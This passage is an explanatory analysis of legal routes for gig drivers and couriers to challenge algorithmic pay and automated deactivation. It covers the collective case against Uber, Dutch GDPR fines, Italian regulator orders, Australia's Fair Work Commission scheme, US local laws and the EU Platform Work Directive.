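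The sample also may not be typical. If drivers who had lost money were three times as likely as others to share their data, two-thirds of a sample could have lost money even if only 40% of all drivers had. The court will also need an estimate of what each driver would have earned without dynamic pay. The Oxford researchers could not separate the effect of dynamic pay from that of other changes, and Uber's lawyers will presumably raise the same problem with Oxera's figures.

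WIE International wants the court to order Uber to stop the automated decisions and the training, and to destroy the driver data it has used for its pricing and allocation models. It also wants compensation for lost income and distress, plus either Uber's profits from the data or the amount by which Uber unjustly enriched itself. An order to stop would correct the system for drivers in all seven countries, while compensation alone would correct past cases and might leave the software unchanged.

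The case is at an early stage, with no public ruling by the start of December 2026. Under Dutch law, the court must decide whether WIE International may represent the drivers before it considers whether Uber broke the law. Drivers who live outside the Netherlands normally have to opt in to this kind of case, so signing them up is especially important.

### How pooling changes the sums

If a UK driver who lost £5,337 in a year had a 30% chance of winning it back in court, her claim would be worth about £1,600 on average. That would not pay a lawyer for years of litigation against Uber, so she would sensibly do nothing, and Uber could ignore her.

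Innsworth Capital is funding the collective case, so drivers pay nothing if it fails. If it succeeds, the funder recovers its costs and can take a success fee of up to 25% of a driver's compensation, or 22.5% for union members. WIE International will ask Uber to pay both. If Uber doesn't, the costs and fee come out of the drivers' compensation, according to WIE International's *Participation Agreement*. A driver with £5,337 in compensation could pay a success fee of £1,334, plus a share of the costs.

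The funder needs a large group to make the case worthwhile. Suppose the case costs £3 million and has the same 30% chance of success. To break even, the funder must earn a £7 million fee if the drivers win, because it has a 70% chance of losing its £3 million. If the fee is 25% of the compensation, the drivers would have to win £28 million, which is the total loss of about 5,200 drivers who each lost £5,337. If only 500 joined, the fee would be too small to justify the risk.

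With 10,000 such drivers, Uber could owe £53 million for each year of dynamic pay. If Uber has a 30% chance of losing, its expected cost is £16 million a year, and each new driver who joins adds about £1,600 to that. Pooling therefore puts pressure on Uber even when drivers are easy to replace or unable to leave. It also works for drivers whose accounts Uber has closed.

But the expected cost may still be too small to make Uber change the system. If Uber gains one pound for every pound that drivers lose, a 30% chance of paying it back leaves Uber 70p ahead on average, and more if many drivers never join the claim. Compensation is a stronger deterrent when the software also raises some drivers' pay, because Uber cannot subtract their gains from what it owes the others. Suppose 67 drivers out of 100 lose £5,337 a year each and the other 33 gain £4,000 each. Uber saves about £226,000 a year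 but could owe £358,000. If all 67 joined, Uber would be better off without the system once its chance of losing in court exceeded 63%. A court order to stop using the system would be effective regardless of these sums, provided that the penalty for ignoring it was high enough.

WIE International planned to seek a settlement before going to court. Under the agreement drivers sign, it alone decides whether an offer is good enough for them. The funder earns its fee from compensation, so an offer of £50 million with no change to the software would suit it better than a promise to restore the old pay formula without compensation. A driver who has already left Uber might also prefer the money, but one who expects to drive for another ten years might prefer the formula. Drivers who dislike the choice can withdraw, but those who do so after the case has begun still owe their share of the costs and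 the fee if they later receive compensation from it.

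## Complaints to regulators and fines

A driver in the EU can also complain for free to her national data protection authority, which can demand documents she would never see and fine the company. One complaint by French drivers led to three fines on Uber totalling more than €1.1 billion. The money doesn't go to the drivers, and Uber is contesting all three.

### From Paris to The Hague

On 12 June 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a French human rights organisation, complained to the CNIL, France's data protection authority, on behalf of 21 Uber drivers, and another 151 joined later. These details come from the first Dutch decision, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023). A press release from PersonalData.IO, *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP)* (2026), dates the complaint to 2019, possibly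 because Brahim Ben Ali and his colleagues had started work on it by then. PersonalData.IO had helped the drivers request their data, and what they learned led to the complaint.

The CNIL could not decide the case itself. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main European office leads the investigation, and Uber's is in Amsterdam. LDH added to its complaint in September 2020, and the CNIL sent the addition to the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, in January 2021. The Dutch authority told Uber on 16 April 2021 that it was investigating, according to its *Besluit tot oplegging bestuurlijke boete* (2024).

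This arrangement let the drivers complain in French to an authority in their own country. But it also added a handover at the start and a step at the end, when the lead authority has to show its draft decision to the other authorities concerned.

### Data requests and transfers to the United States

The first fine, €10 million in December 2023, concerned the obstacles drivers met when they asked Uber for their data. To find the request form in the app, a driver had to open "Help", then "Account and app issues", then "Legal concerns", and tap through several more screens. Uber sent the data as comma-separated files, which spreadsheet programs in France may not show as tables because the French use a comma as the decimal point.

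The 26-page guide to the files was only in English. Uber argued that French drivers could read it because their licensing exam tested English. The Dutch authority pointed out that candidates needed only four correct answers out of 20 in the English part. It also found that Uber's privacy statement was too vague about how long Uber kept drivers' data and where it sent them.

Uber fixed several of these problems before the fine. It added a privacy section to the app in February 2022, which made the form easier to find. It published the guide in French and other languages on 29 June 2022, the day before the investigators finished their report. In November 2022, four months after receiving the report, it added the missing right to data portability to its privacy statement. Uber also said in its reply to the report that it had added instructions for opening the files.

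The investigation is therefore a much more likely cause of these changes than the fine, which came at least a year later. Uber called the issues "low impact", according to Reuters' *Dutch watchdog fines Uber 10 million euros over privacy regulations infringement* (2024). The changes did little to make the data useful. The files that Binns and colleagues analysed for UK drivers still had no trip number to link a payment to a journey.

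The authority classed the two infringements as minor and fined Uber €5 million for each, or 0.42% of the maximum. About 120,000 Uber drivers had been active in Europe, so the €10 million total came to roughly €83 per driver.

The second fine, €290 million in July 2024, concerned drivers' data that Uber stored on American servers, including location records, photos and in some cases criminal and medical information. Uber sent the data without adequate safeguards from 6 August 2021 until 21 November 2023, when it joined a new EU–US data agreement, according to CNIL's *Data transfers outside the EU* (2024). The agreement gave Uber a new legal basis for the transfers, which ended the infringement before the fine, so Uber probably did not have to move any data back to Europe.

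| | First fine | Second fine | Third fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of decision | December 2023 | July 2024 | August 2026 |
| Amount | €10 million | €290 million | €824.99 million |
| Subject | Data requests and privacy information | Transfers to the United States | Automated deactivation and information about it |
| Period of the conduct | May 2018 to 2022 | August 2021 to November 2023 | 2018 to 2022 |
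| Time since the first complaint | 3.5 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| Share of Uber's turnover in the previous year | 0.03% | about 0.8% | 1.85% |

The Dutch authority had also fined Uber €600,000 in 2018 for reporting a data breach too late, in a case unrelated to the French drivers.

### The decision on automated deactivation

The third fine is the only one of the three that concerns decisions about drivers' work. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists the deactivations that, in the Dutch authority's view, involved no human at all:

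- temporary deactivation for suspected fraud
- temporary deactivation for low customer ratings
- permanent deactivation for low customer ratings.

The list does not include permanent deactivation for fraud, which is how the four drivers in the Amsterdam lawsuit lost their accounts. They and Uber disputed whether its staff had done more than a token review. The regulator's case was simpler in one respect, because the regulator did not have to judge the quality of a review if there had been none.

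The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. This made the first infringement harder to challenge, because a driver who doesn't know that software suspended him has no reason to ask for a human to review the decision.

The GDPR caps fines for such infringements at 4% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so the cap was €1.78 billion and the fine was 46% of it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The published summaries do not split the fine between the two infringements.

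The late decision led to a larger fine because Uber's turnover had grown. Its turnover in 2022 was €29.75 billion, so a fine in 2023 at the same 1.85% would have been about €550 million, which is €275 million less for the same conduct.

Uber says the fine is disproportionate because few drivers were affected. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. At that rate, the total over the five years would be 630 drivers, and the fine would be €1.3 million per driver.

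The 126 exclude drivers whom software suspended for suspected fraud. Neither Uber nor the authority has published how many there were, but the number could be much larger, since a fraud filter can suspend a driver over a single detour. Uber also failed to inform drivers who never lost their accounts. Divided among all 120,000 drivers, the fine would be about €6,900 each.

Uber also disputes the regulator's finding that software had permanently removed drivers whose ratings stayed low, and maintains that it never automated permanent deactivation. Records of who opened those 126 cases, and when, could settle this part of the dispute.

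Uber also objects that the authority "examined historic policies that were discontinued years ago" (*Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions*, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). The authority agrees that Uber has ended those policies. This is a weak defence against a fine for past conduct, but it raises the question of why Uber ended them.

### Why Uber stopped

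The fine came about four years after the conduct ended, so it cannot have been the cause. The risk of a fine could have been, but Uber was under several other pressures by 2022:

- In June 2020 LDH complained to the CNIL.
- From July 2020 drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam, and the first rulings came in February and March 2021.
- In April 2021 an international alliance of drivers' unions complained about Uber's deactivations to the Dutch National Contact Point, and the Dutch data protection authority told Uber that it was investigating.
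- In December 2021 the European Commission proposed a law on platform work that included human review of automated decisions.

The Amsterdam appeal judgments of April 2023 came too late to explain the change, but the rulings of March 2021 might explain it. Uber won on deactivation in those rulings by showing that people reviewed its fraud cases, so its lawyers would have had good reason to recommend adding human review wherever software still acted alone.

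The complaint could also have contributed, but it is unclear how long Uber had known that the regulator might look at deactivations. The CNIL says the drivers added to their complaint in 2021, but doesn't say when they first raised deactivations.

Even the end date is uncertain. In the 2023 decision, the Dutch authority dated two infringements only up to June 2022 because its investigators finished their report then. The "2022" in the third decision may likewise be the last year the authority examined, so Uber may have stopped somewhat later.

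Uber told the newspaper covering Steve McDougall's case that it had overhauled its deactivation process in 2022. McDougall worked in the United States, where the GDPR does not protect couriers. If Uber made the same changes there and in Europe at the same time, a European complaint is unlikely to have been the only reason. Legal pressure is a much better explanation if Uber added human review in Europe months or years before it did in the United States. The dates of the changes in each country and Uber's internal documents would help show why it made them, but neither the dates nor the documents are public.

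The evidence that the complaint led to Uber's changes is stronger for data requests, because Uber described one of those changes in its response to the regulator's report. For deactivations, the dates support only the possibility that the complaint was one of several causes.

It is also unclear what Uber changed. In its 2024 decision, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wrote that an average rating below 4.5 could "formerly" lead to exclusion from the platform. Uber may have dropped the rule, or the authority may have been describing old terms that Uber had since reworded. Uber could have ended the infringement by having a person approve each removal. That would have helped a driver whose passengers had confused him with someone else, but not a driver whose 4.4 rating was accurate.

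The unions' complaint was still unresolved after the infringement ended. Uber and the unions could not agree on terms for mediation. In 2025 the National Contact Point recommended that Uber explain its deactivations and give drivers an effective way to complain, according to the OECD. The National Contact Point cannot fine a company that ignores its recommendations.

The CNIL informed the French drivers of the outcome, but there is no sign that any of them got an account back or compensation through the complaint. PersonalData.IO is preparing a class action for compensation. In the Netherlands, fines have so far mattered more than damages, but the first large civil class actions could change that, according to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in the Netherlands* (2026). If the regulator's findings survive Uber's appeal, they would presumably help the drivers in such a case.

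### Fines that companies contest

Uber is contesting all but the first €600,000 of the €1,125.59 million that the Dutch authority has fined it since 2018. It does not have to pay in the meantime because, according to the authority's 2023 decision, an objection suspends the fine. In 2024 Uber said its appeal against the second fine could take years, according to PYMNTS's *Uber Fined $324 Million for EU Data Protection Breach*.

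Other companies also challenge their fines. PPC Land reports that by May 2026, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by regulators had been annulled in court or were being challenged. Adding Uber's latest fine would raise the share to about 46% if nothing else had changed. A Luxembourg court sent a €746 million fine on Amazon back to the regulator, and a court in Rome annulled a €15 million fine on OpenAI.

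The 40% includes fines that courts may still uphold, so it is not a failure rate. Large companies are more likely to appeal against large fines, so the share of money in dispute is probably higher than the share of decisions in dispute.

### A deterrence sum

When a company decides whether to automate suspensions, it doesn't know whether it will be fined, or how much. A rough estimate of the expected cost is

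p × s × F / (1 + r)^t

where p is the chance of a fine, s is the chance that the fine survives appeal, F is its size, t is the number of years until the company pays, and r is the annual rate at which the company discounts future costs.

Suppose a company expects that any fine for five years of automated suspensions would be €825 million. It thinks there is a 10% chance of being fined and an 80% chance that the fine would be upheld. It would pay eight years after the middle of the five-year period, and it discounts future costs by 8% a year.

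| Step | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| The fine is certain and payable at once | €825 million |
| The chance of a fine is only 10% | €82.5 million |
| The fine has an 80% chance of surviving appeal | €66 million |
| The company pays eight years later | €36 million |

That is about €7 million for each year of automated suspensions. If a human review costs €10, the same money would pay for roughly 700,000 reviews a year. A platform with 120,000 drivers could then review each driver nearly six times a year, which should be more than enough.

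But reviews also take time, and a driver who is cheating can continue until the review is done. If each delay costs the company another €40 in fraud, the total cost of a review rises from €10 to €50, and the expected fine equals the cost of only about 140,000 reviews a year. A platform that made more suspensions than that each year would save money by illegally skipping the reviews.

The 10% chance is the least reliable number in this example. From 2018 to 2023 the Dutch authority issued a fine in 0.03% of its cases. At that rate the expected cost would fall from €36 million to about €107,000, or roughly €21,000 a year. Most of those cases were presumably far less serious than a complaint by 172 drivers and a human rights organisation, so Uber's risk was higher. But in 2018 the GDPR had only just taken effect, and Uber had little reason to expect a fine of this size.

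The chance of a fine also depends on whether anyone complains. In research that the authority published in April 2026, almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they can ask for a person to step in when software makes a decision about them. A platform that hides its use of software makes complaints less likely, so Uber's second infringement may have reduced its risk of punishment for the first.

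More complaints help only if regulators can investigate them. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, warned that AI was contributing to the volume of complaints straining its members. If software makes it easy to send thousands of weak complaints, regulators may take longer to reach the strong ones.

In this example, doubling the chance of a fine doubles the expected cost to about €71 million. Halving the delay to four years instead raises it by only about a third, to €49 million. A regulator that cares only about deterrence should therefore prefer to investigate twice as many companies rather than decide each case twice as fast.

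A late decision may not weaken deterrence for a company growing as quickly as Uber. At an 8% discount rate, €825 million in 2026 was worth about €655 million in 2023, more than the €550 million Uber would have owed then. Years of appeal do reduce the cost, because the fine no longer grows with turnover. Delay is much worse for drivers than for the company, since they may be out of work while the regulator investigates.

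### Orders to change the system

An authority can order a company to change its practices as well as fine it for past conduct. The Dutch decision of 2023 contained only a fine, but Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has combined fines with detailed orders.

In July 2021 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million. It found that Foodinho's software could cut riders off from work, and that riders had no proper way to reach a human or contest the decision. It ordered Foodinho to fix this, to check that the data behind its decisions were accurate and relevant, and to prevent discriminatory use of customers' ratings. Foodinho had 60 days to start and a further 90 to finish changing its algorithms. Weeks later, the Garante fined Deliveroo's Italian arm €2.5 million and also ordered it to change how it handled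 riders' data.

Formally, the Garante's decisions required Foodinho and Deliveroo to correct their systems. The decisions covered about 19,000 Foodinho riders and 8,000 Deliveroo riders, few of whom had complained. The Garante also decided much faster than its Dutch counterpart did in Uber's case, and it told the companies what to change while they were still using the software.

But Foodinho complied poorly. In October 2022 a 26-year-old Glovo rider, Sebastian Galassi, died after a road accident during a delivery in Florence. The company then sent him an automated message saying it had deactivated his account for breaking its terms. The Garante opened a new investigation, and in November 2024 it fined Foodinho €5 million. It again found that the company was making automated decisions without the required safeguards, more than three years after ordering it to introduce them.

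This time the Garante also banned Foodinho from using facial recognition to check riders' identities and ordered it to rewrite its deactivation messages. A ban is easier to check than an instruction to make an algorithm fair, because a rider can see whether the app still asks for a face scan. Less is known about how fully Deliveroo complied with its order.

In 2026 a Milan court placed both companies' Italian arms under judicial supervision, in an investigation into whether they had exploited riders through low pay. Under judicial supervision, a court-appointed administrator monitors the company from inside while it keeps operating. This could make promises of reform much harder to break, because an administrator can ask for records every week, while a regulator may not return for years. But the case is mainly about pay and working conditions, so supervision could improve those without changing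 the suspension software.

An order could also carry a daily penalty. In the deterrence example, the €825 million fine had an expected cost of about €7 million a year. A penalty of €20,000 for each day of non-compliance would cost the company slightly more than that, as long as the authority checked compliance and collected the money. The penalty can be much smaller than the fine because the company already knows that the order applies to it. The €4,000 a day that Uber owed two drivers in Amsterdam worked the same way, but was a fifth of the size and covered only their requests for an explanation.

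### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The largest fine depends on Article 22, which restricts solely automated decisions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the individual right in Article 22 with a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws.

The proposal's most important change for platforms is to the contract exception. Currently, a driver can argue that automation was not necessary for her contract because an employee could have made the decision. The proposal would remove this argument by stating that a company may use software alone even if a human could have decided.

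The Commission presented the change as a clarification, and companies do need to know when they may automate. But the proposal would apply to slow decisions as well as urgent ones. A driver's low average over hundreds of trips is not urgent, for example, so a person could easily review it before the platform closed the account.

PPC Land points out that the authority's analysis of Uber would have been different under the proposed text, but Uber could still have lost. It would still have had to show that its contracts made the suspensions necessary, and to tell drivers about the automated decisions. The proposal also kept the right to contest a decision and ask for human intervention.

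But that right helps only people who use it. In the earlier example, a fraud detector flagged 990 honest workers, and a fifth of them appealed. All 990 would get a human review if the platform had to review every flag before acting, but 792 would get none if it had to review only the cases of workers who asked.

The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, dropped the change from its version of the text. The Council and the European Parliament must agree on a common version before it can become law, and the existing Article 22 applies in the meantime.

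If the change returned in those negotiations, it might affect Uber's fine. Dutch law generally lets a company benefit from a more lenient rule that takes effect after the conduct but before the final judgment. Uber could then argue that the new Article 22 should apply to suspensions from 2018, and a long appeal would help Uber by giving the new rule more time to take effect.

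## Legal rights to have a deactivation reviewed

The French drivers' complaint led to a fine of €825 million six years later, but there is no sign that it restored anyone's account. In Australia, drivers have been able to take unfair deactivation claims to the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, since February 2025. The commission can order a platform to reopen an account and pay the worker what they lost in the meantime.

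### Who can claim in Australia

The Fair Work Commission's *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), a ruling on an Uber driver in Adelaide, sets out the scheme. A claimant must be an "employee-like" worker, meaning a self-employed person whose position is close to an employee's. She must do most of the work herself and meet at least two of three conditions: little power to negotiate her contract, earnings no higher than an employee's for similar work, and little say over how she does the job. She must also have worked through the platform regularly for at least six months, so a courier who loses her account after five months has no claim, even if the platform made a serious mistake.

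She has 21 days to apply, and the Commission extends the deadline only in exceptional circumstances. The Commission first considers whether the platform followed the Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code. In Hotak's case, Uber sent him a preliminary notice under the Code, received his reply and then sent a final notice. A worker wins only if the deactivation was inconsistent with the Code, according to the Fair Work Commission's *Application for an unfair deactivation remedy* (2025), the form that starts a claim. The deactivation must also have been unfair, which the Commission decides by considering whether the platform had a valid reason related to the worker's conduct or capacity, whether it followed the Code's procedures, and anything else the Commission thinks relevant.

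Asking whether there was a valid reason could help someone like Sheetal, whose low rating was accurate. The Commission could consider whether a rating of 4.6 was a good enough reason to take away her work, but an order in her favour would leave the cut-off in place for everyone else.

A deactivation for serious misconduct does not count as unfair. Neither does a suspension of up to seven business days if the platform reasonably believes that the suspension is necessary for someone's safety, that the worker has been dishonest or lacks a licence, or that the platform needs the time to investigate one of these issues. A worker who keeps her account but gets fewer orders also has no claim, unless the drop is so severe that she effectively can't work.

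If she wins, the Commission can order the platform to put her back in the position she would have been in without the deactivation and to pay her lost earnings. It must take into account anything she earned elsewhere, and it cannot award any further compensation.

### Mohammad Hotak's claim

On the night of 24 March 2025, Mohammad Hotak picked up three passengers in central Adelaide. Hotak said he told them to stop using drugs in his car and asked them to leave, and that they attacked him from behind before they got out. He called the emergency services immediately, reported the attack at a police station and gave Uber more details by phone. One of the passengers told Uber that Hotak had threatened them with a baseball bat, but he denied having a weapon. Uber sent him a preliminary notice on 29 March, received his written reply the same day and closed his account on 8 April.

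The Commission served his claim on Uber on 5 May. Two weeks later, just before its response was due, Uber reopened the account, which it had not done after his police report, phone call and written reply.

Uber then argued that the case was over because Hotak could work again. He was no longer a person who "has been deactivated", it said, so the Commission had no power to give him anything more. Uber called no witnesses and accepted that it could not show the deactivation had been fair. The three members who heard the case rejected Uber's argument. They said it "would produce unjust consequences", since Uber could avoid paying a worker by reactivating them at any point in the proceedings, according to *Fair Work Commission orders lost pay in landmark victory* (2025) by the Transport Workers' Union (TWU), which represented Hotak. They ordered Uber to reactivate him and told the two sides to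 work out the lost pay.

The ruling matters more for the protection it gives other drivers than for the pay Hotak received. If Uber had won, a platform could have closed accounts carelessly, reopened only those whose owners filed a claim, and paid nothing. Now a platform that reopens an account late owes the driver pay for the weeks it was closed.

The decision came 24 weeks after Uber closed the account, which is hard to reconcile with the law's aim of a quick and informal procedure. Hotak was back at work for most of that time, but a driver whose claim Uber contested until the decision would not have been. Hotak supports his mother and brother and works up to 70 hours a week between Uber and other casual jobs, according to TWU (2025).

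### How many workers claim, and who wins

The Fair Work Commission's file numbers give a rough idea of how many people use the scheme. Hotak filed his first application, number 38 for 2025, on 9 April. An Uber Eats courier filed number 384 on 30 December, which led to *Tanzeel Ur Rehman v Portier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026). If the numbers run in order, the Commission received about nine applications a week between those dates. This rate slightly overstates the number of workers, because some people, like Hotak, file twice.

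At nine a week, deactivation claims would make up only about 1% of the Commission's work. It received 44,075 cases of all kinds in the year to June 2025, according to HRD's *Fair Work Commission's 'workload is unsustainable' within current setup*.

It is harder to tell how most of the claims ended. The TWU said in September 2025 that it had pressed for the reactivation of dozens of workers outside the Commission, and that Hotak's was its first case to reach a hearing. Such settlements are probably the scheme's main benefit to workers, but they produce no public reasons that another driver could cite. Michael Kaine, the union's national secretary, wrote in OwnerDriver, a transport magazine, that Uber had reactivated many drivers "to avoid any closer scrutiny". A company might also reopen an account because it found a mistake on review, and an outsider could not tell which reason applied.

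Workers won several of the early hearings at the Fair Work Commission. Uber lost in October and November, in *Shahid Mansoor v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025) and *Sajid Saleem Warraich v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd Trading AS Uber* (2025). Amazon lost in December, in *Gopal Bandameeda v Amazon Commercial Services Pty Ltd* (2025), and had to reactivate the worker and pay lost earnings. These rulings are weak evidence about the other 380 or so files, because they are few and unions tend to bring strong cases to a hearing.

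Uber removed one driver in September 2025 after four riders complained of rude and aggressive behaviour, including suggestive remarks to two young women. The Commission dismissed his claim and then refused him permission to appeal. In November 2026 the Federal Court dismissed his challenge and ordered him to pay costs because he had brought it without reasonable cause, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court dismisses Uber driver’s challenge to deactivation* (2026). He had prepared his submissions with a large language model, and the court attributed his misunderstandings of the law to it. Such tools make it much easier to file a claim without a lawyer, but a lawyer might have advised him to drop the case.

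### Three speeding complaints

Uber's main objection to the scheme is that it puts dangerous drivers back on the road. The company's best example is a driver whom three passengers reported within four months. One said he had swerved and hit potholes while texting and using YouTube, and the other two said he had been speeding while on Instagram or the phone. So (2026), in *Uber claims gig worker laws are jeopardising passenger safety*, gives the speeds that Uber said it had recorded:

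| Trip | Recorded speed | Limit | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 93 km/h | 60 km/h | 33 km/h |
| Second | 89 km/h | 40 km/h | 49 km/h |
| Third | 92 km/h | 80 km/h | 12 km/h |

The driver denied everything, pointed to a clean record over 6,000 trips and suggested that the passengers had been drunk. Commissioner Stephen Crawford ordered Uber to take him back. None of the three passengers had given evidence, and Crawford thought they might simply have disliked the driver. Uber had not supplied enough of the raw driving data for Crawford to accept its reading of the speeds, and it had told the driver too little about the complaints for him to answer them properly.

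That last suggestion is more plausible than it sounds. If passengers falsely report a driver for something like this on one trip in 5,000, an honest driver who makes 1,000 trips in four months has about a 0.1% chance of collecting three false reports in that time. On a platform with 100,000 honest drivers, about 115 would. Three complaints are a good reason to check the speed records, which should then settle the matter. If Uber's figures were right, this driver was a danger to his passengers, and Uber could probably have shown it by producing the data behind those figures.

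Uber has appealed and asked for a stay of the order. It says Crawford ignored the risk of identifying the passengers to the driver, and decided the case from the written record even though the outcome depended on the driver's credibility. According to So, however, the driver's account held up in cross-examination.

*Remuneration and reactivation for driver after Uber failed to handle misconduct complaints* (McNamara, 2026) describes another case, in which the Commission reactivated a driver with more than 15 safety and conduct complaints because Uber had not followed the Code. Such a driver could win even if some of the complaints were true, which would put later passengers at risk. I think this is the most serious objection to the scheme. But the platform can do a lot to avoid that result by telling the driver what each complaint alleges and keeping the trip data. It can also suspend the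 driver for seven business days while it investigates.

The exception for serious misconduct gives platforms another defence, but its limits are unclear. In a Fair Work Commission case about alleged sexually inappropriate behaviour, Uber has argued that the Code does not apply when it removes someone for serious misconduct. If an accusation were enough to trigger the exception, a platform could avoid the Code by alleging serious misconduct. If the Commission required proof to a criminal standard, it would have to reinstate some people who had harassed passengers. An independent review of Australia's workplace reforms recommended in its draft that the law state more clearly how much evidence such cases need, according to Business Chamber Queensland's *Further workplace relations changes for employers under Closing Loopholes review*.

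### State and city laws in the United States

Most American drivers have no tribunal like Australia's and depend on the platform's own appeal. The best figure on outcomes comes from Chicago, where the news site Capital & Main obtained the city's data. POWER Orlando's *Rideshare drivers want a fair hearing before losing their jobs* (2026), a republished version of the site's story, reports that platforms deactivated more than 30,000 drivers between January 2019 and July 2026 and reinstated about 3.5% of them. The data do not show how many drivers appealed or how many deserved to lose their accounts. But even if only one in ten deactivations was a mistake, at least 65% of the wrongly deactivated drivers were not reinstated.

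Gregory Hardin, an Uber driver who says he had high ratings, logged in from a new iPhone, and Uber flagged his account for being in use on another device. Uber deactivated him two weeks after he bought the phone. He wrote a long appeal and emailed repeatedly, but he says Uber did not change its decision.

A 2021 Seattle ordinance was the first in the country to let ride-hailing drivers take a deactivation to arbitration. A city-backed Driver Resolution Center represented them. *Deactivation with and without Representation* evaluates the centre's work up to January 2023, using a survey of 134 drivers, focus groups with 16 and a statistical analysis. It argues that platforms often fail to follow their own deactivation policies, and that an outside representative is much better placed to notice this than a driver who is less familiar with the policies.

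Washington State then replaced the city's scheme for ride-hailing drivers with its own. Under the 2022 state law, a driver can ask for the platform's reasons and evidence, and a Driver Resource Center can represent her for free. The two sides first have 30 days to try to settle informally. If they fail, a panel that includes a neutral member decides whether the platform had just cause, and can award back pay. Some kinds of deactivation cannot be appealed under the law. For those that can, it gives drivers more protection than Australia's law in one respect, because the platform must justify the removal even if it fully followed its procedure.

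A separate Seattle ordinance, in force since January 2025, covers couriers and other app workers. It requires platforms to publish reasonable rules, give 14 days' notice of most deactivations, hand over the records behind them and have a person review any challenge. The platform makes the first decision, and a worker who disagrees can go to the city's labour office or to court. Uber and Instacart sued before the ordinance took effect, arguing among other things that it violated their freedom of speech, but the federal courts refused to suspend it while the case continued.

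New York City's council approved a rule in December 2025 that requires just cause for deactivating ride-hailing drivers. Illinois took a different approach in August 2026, with a law that lets drivers form a union and makes possible an appeals process in which the union can represent them. Illinois House Democrats describe the law as a way to hold companies accountable for deactivations. Its effect will depend on what the union and the companies agree, because the law leaves much of the process undecided.

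### The EU's Platform Work Directive

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating the software as well as the dismissal. Its Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) presumes that people are employees if a platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise. But the rules on automated systems mostly protect self-employed workers too. Four articles matter most for someone who wants to challenge a decision:

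| Article | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| 9 | Tell workers in writing, by their first day, which automated systems monitor them or decide about them, the main factors and their relative importance, and the grounds for suspending or closing accounts |
| 10 | Evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, together with workers' representatives. Employ people with the training and authority to overrule the software. Have a human take every decision to restrict, suspend or close an account |
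| 11 | Explain decisions that software made or supported. Give written reasons by the day a suspension or closure takes effect, and answer a request for review within two weeks |
| 13 | Inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing automated systems or changing them substantially |

Under these rules, the courier with a fraud score of 75 would know before anyone accused him that repeat orders from one customer count heavily, and he would get written reasons on the day his account closed. The right to an explanation covers decisions that software only supported, so he would not first have to prove that no human was involved, as drivers relying on Article 22 of the GDPR have had to.

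Unlike the Australian law, the directive can also require a platform to change its system because of a single case. If a review finds that a decision infringed a worker's rights, Article 11 requires the platform to correct it within two weeks or, if that is impossible, to pay compensation. The platform must also take steps to prevent such decisions in future, if necessary by changing the software or no longer using it. Article 10 imposes a similar duty when the regular evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination. A courier who won his account back could therefore argue that the law requires the platform to change its fraud detector.

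But the platform conducts the review. A worker who gets a poor answer must still go to a national court or complain to the data protection authority, which can impose fines on the same scale as under the GDPR. Both the court and the authority would find it difficult to check a platform's claim that it had modified the parameters.

Article 10 requires a human decision even when a suspension is urgent, so platforms can reasonably object that they would have to keep staff on duty around the clock. But the workload looks manageable. If a first look took ten minutes, the 1,940 flags in the earlier example would take about 323 hours, or two months of one person's time. The greater danger is that reviewers would spend only a few seconds on each flag.

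### After the deadline

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, according to a count by the news site EUobserver, cited in Haász (2026). About ten others had finished their consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. On the eve of the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) reported in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Simet and Bacciarelli, who work at Human Rights Watch, want the European Commission to act promptly against the latecomers.

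Until Germany turns the directive into national law, a driver in Berlin generally cannot enforce it against a private company such as Uber. German courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but they cannot impose a two-week deadline on Uber that existing law does not contain.

The EU's Court of Justice can fine a country for being late to put a directive into national law, but the money doesn't go to the people who lacked the protection. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistle-blowers, and Spain €6.8 million plus €19,700 a day over one on work-life balance.

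The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, adopted its first convention on platform work in 2026. Simet and Bacciarelli see it as a worldwide minimum. The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and they must then put it into their own law, so deactivated drivers cannot yet file a claim under it. It might matter most in countries such as Kenya or Lebanon, where drivers have neither the GDPR nor a scheme like Australia's, if those countries ratify it.

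### Whether repeated rulings change the platform

The Australian rulings have repeatedly found similar faults. In May 2026 the Commission ordered Uber to reinstate another driver because it had told him too little about the allegations and had not investigated them properly (Sadler, 2026, *Uber ordered to reinstate driver accused of dangerous driving*). Crawford made much the same criticism in September.

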